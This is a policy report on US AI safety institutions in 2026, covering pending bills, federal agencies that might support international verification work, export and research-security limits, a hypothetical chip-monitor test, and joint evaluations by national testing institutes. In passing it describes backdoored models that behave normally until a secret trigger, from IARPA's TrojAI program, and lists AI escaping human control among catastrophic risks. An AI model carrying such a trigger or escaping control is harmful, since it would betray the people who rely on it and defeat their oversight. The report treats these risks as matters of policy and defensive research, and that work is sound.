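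Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry, including findings on biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that the hope is for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do this work. Optimists expect a tiny office deep inside the Commerce Department to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the President. If its testers found something alarming, they could report it more directly to someone able to act.

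The evidence so far favors the pessimistic view, though there isn't much for either. Neither the money nor the prominence has arrived, and the Commerce Department has no seat on the Super Intelligence Force. But the center had stopped publishing by August, apparently before the new reporting arrangement began, so the arrangement probably isn't the reason. An informal arrangement is also hard to check from outside, because no public rule states who may change or withhold a report. This is a practical problem for a foreign testing institute, which would want to know, before sharing its own findings, who in Washington will read them and whether a joint result can be published.

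### Putting the center into law

The least controversial proposal would write the center into law, so that closing it would take an act of Congress. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the center within NIST under its fourth name, the "Center for AI Security and Innovation."

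The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. According to Roll Call, Obernolte conceded that nobody yet knew how much the center needed, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, promised to work on the figure before the bill reached the House floor.

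None of this has changed the center's budget. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, and five weeks later the Associated Press still reported the same yearly allocation as in fiscal 2026.

Earlier in June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much broader proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It is a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft runs to 269 pages, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and covers frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The center would get a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, write voluntary standards and track foreign competitors. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* put funding for evaluating frontier models at $300 million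 over three years, which averages to the same $100 million a year that Obernolte later sought in committee.

The draft is the proposal most openly concerned with work abroad, since its fourth title covers "Research, Development, and International Cooperation". But a heading is weak evidence that the draft would fund such work, and the $300 million is for evaluating models. The draft would also block many state AI laws for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, although several Democrats supported it.

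### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, with binding rules on frontier AI. Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer:

- Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
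- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety plan, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess continuously whether its safeguards are good enough.

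Safeguards are "good enough" if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as escaping human control or giving weapons assistance that is not otherwise publicly available. This test gives assessors a lot of discretion. Two competent firms could disagree about the same model because nobody has a reliable way to quantify the benefits or the risk.

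The bill would give these powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the verifiers and receive incident reports. It would also address a gap in Executive Order 14409. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary company from earlier, is a very large developer, and its verifier finds that a model can disable power-grid controllers. If the verifier judges the danger imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, then for 90 days at a time on a written finding. Larkspur could demand a quick hearing where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

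This would become the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use an export letter for that purpose, as they may have done in June, though they might argue that foreign access was a separate concern.

In return, states could not impose new requirements on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The bill's sponsors mean to displace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to PolicyRisk (2026), a legislative tracking service, the bill would also give verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits and exempt their assessments from public records requests. Outsiders would therefore have few ways to discover that a verifier had done poor work.

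The sponsors' summary doesn't include a program of joint work with other countries or money for one. Companies would have to take widely accepted international methods into account in their safety plans, which might bring American and foreign practice closer together. The incident reports could also be useful abroad if a later law or agreement let the Under Secretary share them.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

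Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would hire its own verifier. A verifier that wants to keep a customer has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in financial auditing. The bill's main protections are licensing and a yearly report by Congress's audit office on the verifiers' independence.

On September 28, Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh proposed a stronger remedy in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They call for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits, so that developers could not choose a lenient auditor. It would be separate from the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws.

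AI companies would join the system voluntarily and fund it through fees. The fees would spare taxpayers most of the cost and make the auditors less dependent on yearly appropriations. But the developers with the most to hide would have the least reason to join. A mandatory fee for every frontier developer would avoid this problem, but Congress would have to pass a binding law, and bills of that kind have so far stalled.

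Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under federal supervision partly because of recent Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the President's power to remove officials at independent agencies. They argue that if agencies can no longer be very independent, Congress should build independence into the bodies those agencies oversee. CAISSI's recent history gives this argument some support. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so a White House that could pressure CAISSI could probably pressure the clearinghouse too.

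The fees would finance audits of companies' models, not research with other governments. An accreditation standard could still help with joint work later, because a foreign regulator is more likely to accept an American audit if it knows what the auditor had to prove to be accredited.

### The bill that Cruz stopped

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, is the main Senate sponsor of mandatory review. His earlier bill, S. 5061, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). That minimum is small for a company with billions in quarterly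 revenue.

On September 29, while AI executives were meeting Trump at the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass a newer and simpler bill. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) gives its name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected.

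Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and adopt safety plans. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Foreign scientists would find the board easier to work with than the NSA because it would be a civilian body.

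Cruz said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", warned against legislating hastily, and described AI as a race with China. His worry about concentrated power is reasonable, since the same department sent the June export letter. But that worry supports adding hearings and appeals, as the FRONTIER Act does, rather than leaving the department with its current unclear powers. The demand to override state laws is harder to settle, since many Democrats see those laws as the country's only binding rules on frontier AI.

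Senate leaders can still schedule a debate and a vote after an objection, and Cruz said he was working on a separate bill on catastrophic risk with Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Earlier that month, Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September.

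The 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing AI models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a program that would require any developer above a set level of compute to have its models tested before they reach the market. In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Other senators have gone further, with John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announcing a bill on AI "kill switches", or ways to shut a model down, and Bernie Sanders of Vermont seeking a ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*,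 found no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley proposals.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Last reported step | Work with other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, center in statute | Obernolte | House committee approval, June 2026 | One sum for the whole center; no separate amount reported for foreign work |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Part of one title; no separate amount reported |
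| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte, Trahan | Introduced, July 2026 | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061 | Warner | Introduced, 2026 | None reported |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, Schatz | Objection by Cruz, September 29, 2026 | None reported |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Push for a vote, September 2026 | None reported |

A bill with no clause on foreign work doesn't necessarily prevent it. The center ran joint tests with its British counterpart even though no law required them. But without such a clause, joint work has to compete with every other demand on a small budget, and a director can drop it without asking Congress.

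### A committee for AI, and the next Congress

Any bill that has not passed by January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers in November. AI quickly became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. On November 19 Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, calling for a "day-one plan" on AI. He favors outside evaluation of models and suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

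Hickenlooper also proposed a select committee, a special panel to help the Senate keep up with AI. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to act. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026) reported that Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee, with members from both chambers, and for mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* (2026) backs a similar idea because of the danger from automated AI research.

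Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, sees the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946 as a model for AI oversight. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills directly to the floor of each chamber. From 1954, the President also had to submit agreements on nuclear cooperation with other countries to the committee before they took effect. An AI committee with the same powers could oversee joint technical work abroad as well as rules at home. But if that one committee failed, oversight of both could fail. The atomic committee grew close to the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

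In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are forming an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group with no power over legislation. In the Senate, Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 seats. Ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes, so Democrats would still need at least four Republicans, and then either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

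## Which agencies could support an international effort, and what limits them

No federal agency has the job of running technical AI work with other countries, though several have some of what the job requires. CAISI can test models but has little money to spare for work abroad. The table compares the other main candidates, including DARPA and IARPA, which pay outside teams to attempt risky research for the military and the intelligence agencies, respectively.

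| Body | What it could contribute | Closest past work | Legal basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Negotiators; payments to international bodies | Paying for nuclear inspection equipment | Its general role in foreign relations; the yearly foreign affairs bill | Few AI engineers |
| Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration | Engineers, secure sites, supercomputers | Instruments for checking nuclear agreements | Atomic Energy Act and later laws | Tight limits on Chinese visitors |
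| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Open research grants; joint calls with foreign funders | University grants for AI safety | National Science Foundation Act of 1950 | No secret work; growing restrictions on Chinese partners |
| DARPA and IARPA | Ambitious engineering projects | Research on hidden flaws in AI models | Defense and intelligence laws | Military and intelligence sponsorship |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Knowledge of real attacks | Security guidance written with four allies | The NSA's security mission; the June 2026 memorandum | Secrecy |
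| Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security | Records of chip exports | Visits to foreign buyers | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Patchy knowledge of chips after sale |
| Treasury | Warnings about software flaws | Cyber exercises with other finance ministries | Executive Order 14409, for the clearinghouse | Little AI expertise |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Coordination among agencies | Managing the science agreement with China | A 1976 law | The Wolf Amendment; no large research budget |

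### Energy and State

The Energy Department is the strongest candidate for work on verification. Its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the country's nuclear weapons and funds research on detecting foreign nuclear tests and materials. For decades, engineers at laboratories such as Los Alamos and Sandia have built seals, cameras and radiation detectors for use in places where the host may have a reason to cheat. Such a device may have to show whether a container holds a warhead without revealing how the warhead works. A meter on AI chips would likewise have to work without revealing the model.

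The engineers' experience with tamper-evident casings and with letting a rival examine American equipment would help more than the radiation detectors, which would be useless in a data center.

The laboratories can also work with classified information that AI companies don't have. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic announced a classifier that flags conversations about making nuclear weapons. Anthropic would have struggled to test the classifier alone, because much of what an expert would look for is secret.

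The department also has computers and money for AI, but they are for the Genesis Mission, a federal program it leads to use AI in scientific research. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee in July that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to the program, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). A safety project could use the same computers if officials gave it time on them.

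Starting in 2009, the Department of Energy ran a ten-year clean energy research center with China's science ministry, with more than 1,000 participants from American universities, laboratories and companies. Officials on both sides praised it, but some American firms complained that it paid too little attention to protecting their inventions and helped China's electric car industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). A verification project would produce less commercially valuable technology, but the companies whose chips it measured might also object that their inventions were poorly protected.

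Repeating that today would be harder. Much of the verification experience is at the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), and since April 2025 a defense law has barred Chinese citizens from their non-public areas unless the department grants a waiver.

The State Department would be involved in almost any formal arrangement, because federal law requires agencies to consult the Secretary of State before they sign an international agreement. The department can also pay for technical work. Since 1977 it has funded a program that supplies equipment, training and experts to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. American laboratories do much of the program's engineering. This is probably the closest existing model for a federal fund for AI verification, but AI has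 no equivalent of the IAEA to use the tools that such a fund would pay for.

The State Department's own scientific capacity is in doubt. In late 2024 the United States had 60 science agreements with foreign partners, including Japan, Brazil and the European Union, and more than 2,000 agreements under them. A State Department office negotiated and oversaw the main ones. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) notes press reports from April 2025 that the department would close this office. If it closes, the agreements can remain in force, but another office would have to vet projects and deal with breaches.

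### The research funders

NSF would suit openly published research. It has arrangements with UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, for joint calls, which invite teams from both countries to apply together. Each funder usually pays its own researchers, so American scientists can work with foreign colleagues without sending much American money abroad.

NSF has also paid for AI safety research. In 2023 it launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a university grant program it funded with Open Philanthropy, a private funder. NSF could issue a joint call for proposals on the same subject with Britain or Japan without any new kind of authority. But its funding is uncertain. At the July hearing, several Democrats questioned the administration's proposed cuts to the agency, and Kratsios denied that the White House had interfered in individual grants.

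DARPA and IARPA have done more work on the security of AI models. IARPA's TrojAI program, which began in 2019, worked on detecting backdoors, where someone has trained a model to behave normally until it meets a secret trigger. For example, a model might recognize every stop sign except one with a yellow sticker. NIST ran the tests that compared different teams' methods. DARPA's GARD program worked on defenses against inputs designed to fool a model. Both kinds of work would be useful in joint testing, since a government that relies on another country's model would want to know whether it contains a backdoor.

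DARPA can include people from friendly countries in its programs. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, gave prizes for automated systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. The winning team came from Georgia Tech, Samsung's research arm, and two South Korean universities.

These agencies could start on a small scale without a new law. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, proposes that DARPA and NSF lead a research consortium with companies and universities. One priority would be AI hardware security, including secure environments for large training runs, which overlaps with verification. The agencies already have authority to award prizes and sign flexible contracts called "other transactions", which avoid many ordinary purchasing rules. NSF can also make small, fast grants. Kraprayoon cites a finding that more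 than 10% of projects in an earlier NSF program of this type were linked to transformative results.

Kraprayoon suggests moving 5% to 10% of existing AI research funds into this work, but concedes that a program without its own funding would start smaller and be less stable. The proposal is for American research, and adding foreign partners would raise administrative costs, which are easy to underestimate when grants are small.

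Executive Order 14409 also told the White House budget office and two federal cybersecurity offices to find grant money for research on using AI to detect software flaws. The deadline was July 2, according to the Congressional Research Service. Like the DARPA and IARPA programs, this research would strengthen American defenses first. A Chinese institute would be unlikely to accept money from an American military or intelligence agency, and some universities in friendly countries would hesitate.

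### The NSA, the export bureau, the Treasury and the White House

The NSA's AI Security Center, formed in 2023, knows about attacks that university researchers never see. In 2024 it joined other American agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in publishing guidance on running AI systems securely. Joint tests with those four countries would be the easiest to arrange because of their intelligence ties with the United States. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers. Sharing those details with more governments would give hackers more systems to attack.

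The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has the best federal records of where advanced chips have gone. A company that applies for an export license has to state the buyer, the destination and the intended use, and the bureau's officers sometimes visit buyers to check. The records would help inspectors decide which data centers to look at first. They are much less reliable for finding where chips are now, because buyers resell chips and smugglers lie on forms. A chip sold within the United States needs no export license, so the bureau may have no record of it.

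The Bureau of Industry and Security has far more money than CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for it in fiscal 2027. But its main job regarding China is to keep advanced technology out of the country, and its officers need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to visit buyers there. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that a monitoring tool designed by the bureau was meant to find smuggled chips. The bureau could supply data to an international project more easily than it could lead one.

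The Treasury is an unusual candidate. It leads the federal clearinghouse for software flaws. It has also co-chaired a G7 group of financial cyber experts with the Bank of England, and the group has rehearsed how governments would respond to an attack on banks in several countries at once. An AI incident channel would need similar practice. If an AI agent attacked payment systems in New York and Frankfurt, the Treasury would already know whom to call. It would be less useful for an incident at a laboratory or a power company.

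The White House science office makes no large research grants, but it can get agencies to agree on priorities and keep them from funding the same work twice. It would be the natural coordinator of a program spread over the Energy Department, NSF and CAISI, but it faces a restriction on work with China that those three do not.

### The Wolf Amendment

Congress has included the Wolf Amendment in yearly spending laws since 2011. It applies to NASA and the White House science office, but not to the Energy Department, the State Department, NSF or the Commerce Department.

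The text the House considered in January, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), bars NASA and the science office from using the act's money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with a Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically authorizes the activity. The ban also covers planning such a program. The word "bilaterally" leaves room for meetings where China is one of several countries. A separate provision bars NASA from using the money to host official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

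A narrow exception allows an activity if NASA or the science office, after consulting the FBI, certifies that it poses no risk of passing China technology or information with security or economic implications. The agency must also certify that the activity will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The certification must include the agenda, main participants, place and time, and must reach the FBI and the appropriations committees at least 30 days before the activity. The text gives neither the FBI nor the committees a formal veto. For AI, the "no risk" requirement is the difficult one, because few technical meetings about advanced chips could meet it.

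In 2011 the Government Accountability Office found that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials, in violation of a spending clause that restricted its dealings with China. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not use the clause to stop the President's chosen representatives from conducting diplomacy. A president who wanted OSTP to lead AI talks with Beijing could rely on that opinion, but would face a dispute with the congressional committees that fund the office.

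The restriction still applies in early December 2026 under a stopgap funding law. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 spending act for commerce and science on January 23, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. On September 2 he signed the stopgap, which funds the government through December 11, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* continues funding "under the authority and conditions" of the previous year's acts, so the Wolf Amendment remains in force. Congress will have to renew the amendment in the next funding law, and it probably will, having kept it for 15 years.

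Other agencies face a lighter requirement under another clause in the January text, which makes the Commerce Department, NASA and NSF report to Congress every quarter on official travel to China. A CAISI scientist could therefore fly to Beijing for a technical meeting, but Congress would hear about it within months.

### The science agreement with China

The United States and China signed their Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement in 1979. Agencies make their own arrangements under it, and by 2024 there were about 30 agency protocols on subjects from farming to nuclear safety. The agreement doesn't oblige either country to do any particular project. The White House science office is the American executive agent for the agreement, which is awkward because the Wolf Amendment restricts that office.

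Critics in Congress argued that China had used the agreement to advance its military aims. American patent officials had also identified more than 400 Chinese patents, tied to projects under the agreement, that China commercialized without commercial benefit to the United States. The agreement lapsed in August 2024. In December the two governments signed an amended version, backdated to August 27, that runs until August 2029 unless one side ends it sooner.

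The amended US-China science and technology agreement excludes "critical or emerging technologies", according to American officials quoted in VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*. The Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* lists AI and quantum computing among the excluded fields. The agreement now covers basic research in fields such as weather, oceans and geology, and only between the two governments. The State Department reviews each proposed project, followed by other agencies in a process led by the White House. Either side can cancel a project if the other acts in bad faith.

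The exclusion means that an agency needs a separate agreement for joint AI research, but it doesn't make that research illegal. The two governments have shown that they can make such an agreement when their leaders want one. At their September 2026 summit, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

An AI project outside the agreement would have to negotiate equivalents of the protections in the amended text that American scientists would want. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* describes a clause against arbitrarily detaining people, or banning them from leaving the country, in connection with work under the agreement. The agreement also has an annex on sharing government data.

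An international agreement would also need careful translation. China IPR, a blog on Chinese intellectual property law, points out that the English text of one agreement with China makes joint work subject to each country's "regulations", while the Chinese text uses a word for a lower-ranking kind of rule. A Chinese ministry might exploit the difference to change who owns a joint invention. In an agreement about monitoring chips, a similar mismatch over a word like "training" could cause a dispute about whether anyone had cheated.

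### Export rules on shared knowledge

The export rule that affected Anthropic's foreign employees in June would also apply to joint research. If an engineer in Tennessee shows a Chinese colleague the controlled design of an advanced chip, that is a "deemed export" and may need a license. So can a conversation, or letting someone inspect equipment closely enough to learn how it works. The rule doesn't cover sharing with American citizens, permanent residents or people with asylum.

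Published information is generally exempt from these controls. So are the results of fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A joint paper on how to estimate a chip's workload from its power use would probably qualify. But the exemption covers only the results of the research. Controlled information used in the research, such as a chipmaker's confidential drawings, still needs a license.

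This favors inspection devices with open designs. Both sides would want to examine a device's design anyway before trusting it. A device that depends on a secret method for detecting tampering would be harder to share legally and harder for the other side to trust.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, authorizes the export control rules. They also apply to allies, but license requirements are usually much lighter for a British engineer than for a Chinese one. The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations, including many Chinese research institutes and technology companies, that need a license for American goods and technology that others can often buy without one.

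### Research-security rules

Newer restrictions limit which institutions American researchers may work with. In July 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of foreign institutions that it considers a risk for technology transfer. The list now has 130 names, 88 of them Chinese, and the additions included Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The Chinese commerce ministry called the policy discriminatory and promised "necessary measures", according to *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. China could respond with its own restrictions.

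NSF had decided case by case whether to allow partnerships with organizations on federal restricted lists, but it is moving to a full ban, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. In a July 8 letter, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, the agency told researchers that its money could not pay for work with listed organizations or their employees. Lead researchers also could not hold a post at a listed institution or take its money during the grant. The letter was advance notice, and the ban will bind researchers only once NSF's new grant guidance takes effect, which the agency intended for fiscal 2027.

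The lists covered hundreds of Chinese institutions but omitted some leading ones, including Tsinghua University, according to 观察者网's *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. It was also unclear in July what counted as collaboration, for example whether it included discussing results at a conference or sharing credit on a paper for separate work. Researchers need to know before they apply, because they have to certify that they comply.

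In May the White House budget office proposed a still broader rule for federal grants that would, in effect, extend the Wolf Amendment to all federally funded science, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). It would cover Chinese institutions that are not on any list. Through December 11, the stopgap law bars the office from finalizing the rule. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from the biology society AIBS, urges Congress to continue the block and warns that some agencies are already writing parts of the rule into their own policies.

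The proposal is not in force as of early December, but it could change the legal position within weeks. It would affect universities most because they depend on grants, whereas contractors run most of the national laboratories under separate agreements with the Energy Department.

### One test, and who could stop it

Suppose engineers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Energy Department site with long experience in nuclear inspection, want to test a chip monitor with an imaginary Beijing institute called Qinghe. The device sits in a server rack and estimates how much computing the chips do. Each team would install one in its own data center, then visit the other's to check that nobody had altered it. They would need several permissions:

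1. The Energy Department has to approve the project and pay for it. The stopgap law mainly continues activities that agencies carried out in fiscal 2026, so the laboratory would have to fit the test into an existing program or wait. The energy secretary could refuse, and Congress could forbid the spending.
2. The two governments need an arrangement outside the science agreement, because that agreement excludes AI. The State Department or the White House could refuse. If the White House science office helped to plan the project with China, it would first have to make the Wolf Amendment certification. The National Security Council's staff could take its place.
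3. The Commerce Department has to license any controlled hardware, software or design information that reaches Qinghe's engineers, in either country. The Defense, Energy and State departments review such applications and can object.
4. The laboratory has to check Qinghe and its staff against the restricted lists. If Qinghe is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department would probably refuse a license. An American university could not use an NSF grant to join the project with a listed institute once the new ban takes effect.
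5. Qinghe's engineers need American visas and the Energy Department's permission to enter the laboratory. Consular officers or the department's security staff could turn them away. At Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia they would also need the special waiver.
6. The chipmaker and the owners of the data centers have to agree. A chip company could refuse to reveal how its product reports power use, or object to a foreign team handling its equipment.
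7. Chinese authorities have to approve the visits, the export of Qinghe's technology and the transfer of test data. Any of these could fail, and China's 2021 Data Security Law has made it harder to take data out of the country.

None of the American rules described here forbids the test outright. Most leave the decision to officials who answer to the President, so a president who wanted the test could probably get it approved. Without that support, one reluctant department could delay it for months, and officials would gain little by taking the risk of approving it.

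If the engineers published the full design, each side would build its own copy and exchange results, which would remove the need for many of the licenses and visits. But they would learn less, because this would not test one of the hardest parts of verification, which is checking a device that the other side has had in its possession. They could also run the test in a third country with several governments taking part. The Wolf Amendment would then matter less, but the export rules would still apply.

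If the partner were a British laboratory, the Wolf Amendment and the restrictions on Chinese institutions would not apply. The project would still need money, an agreement, the chipmaker's consent, and perhaps a license for the most sensitive technology.

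## International technical work so far and the American part in it

The chip-monitor test with Qinghe is imaginary, and Washington's actual work with China on AI has so far been limited to statements and meetings. Governments have signed statements about AI and held many meetings, but they have produced far fewer technical products, such as test results, shared software and written methods. Nearly all of those products came from work among allies.

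### The network of testing institutes

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of government institutes that test AI. Its founding statement set no specific goals or mechanisms, as CSIS noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The signatories wrote only that cooperation "may include" coordinating research and developing model evaluations together. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy and Germany signed the founding statement but did not become members.

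The Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting in San Francisco that November. Members and private donors announced more than $11 million there for research on synthetic content (AI-generated pictures, sound and text), according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. The money was not for testing whether models can help with hacking or weapons. The American share, $3.8 million, was to go through USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled the following year.

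The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (cybersecurity) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta | Two open-weight models | Two models as agents and two as judges in the fraud and leaks part |
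| Tasks | School arithmetic, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Refusing harmful requests, for example about crime or private data | Carrying out tasks without leaking data or helping fraud; hacking tasks |
| Languages | Fourteen, in the general knowledge test | Ten, including Telugu and Kiswahili | Nine, in the fraud and leaks part |
| United States | Ran the tests with the other two | Not on the published list for the language work | Absent |

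According to NIST, the three institutes acknowledged that the pilot's tests were probably saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for the results to tell them apart. The institutes wanted to find out what happens when three teams run the same test in three places. Their experts met every week during the testing and found that scores changed with small differences in method and in the shortcuts that make a model cheaper to run. For example, if the London team runs a compressed copy of a model and the Washington team runs the full one, they aren't testing quite the same thing.

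For the language exercise, the testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and had both people and an AI model grade the replies. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gave the first results, and the full version followed in January 2026 as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Both the models' safeguards and the AI grader worked better in some languages than in others. A team that had checked its grader only in English could get wrong results in Telugu without noticing. The testers also concluded that translated prompts have to suit local conditions as well as be grammatical. A fraud question about American Social Security numbers would be a poor test in Kenya.

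Agents are even harder to compare, because the score depends on the tools and the simulated environment as well as the model. The institutes said in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that they were mainly studying the method, not the scores. In the part on fraud and leaks, AI judges assessed the agents' behavior first, and human reviewers could then consult those verdicts when making their own assessments. This probably made the reviewers agree with the AI judges more often than they otherwise would have, so any agreement is weak evidence that the judges are reliable.

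When the United States stopped taking part is a little unclear. The language report leaves it off the list of participants, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026), which tracks each institute's role, reports that it was absent only from the agent exercise. The February 2025 round also had a cybersecurity part, which may explain the difference. The same paper found no joint exercise after July 2025. Companies have released several generations of models since then.

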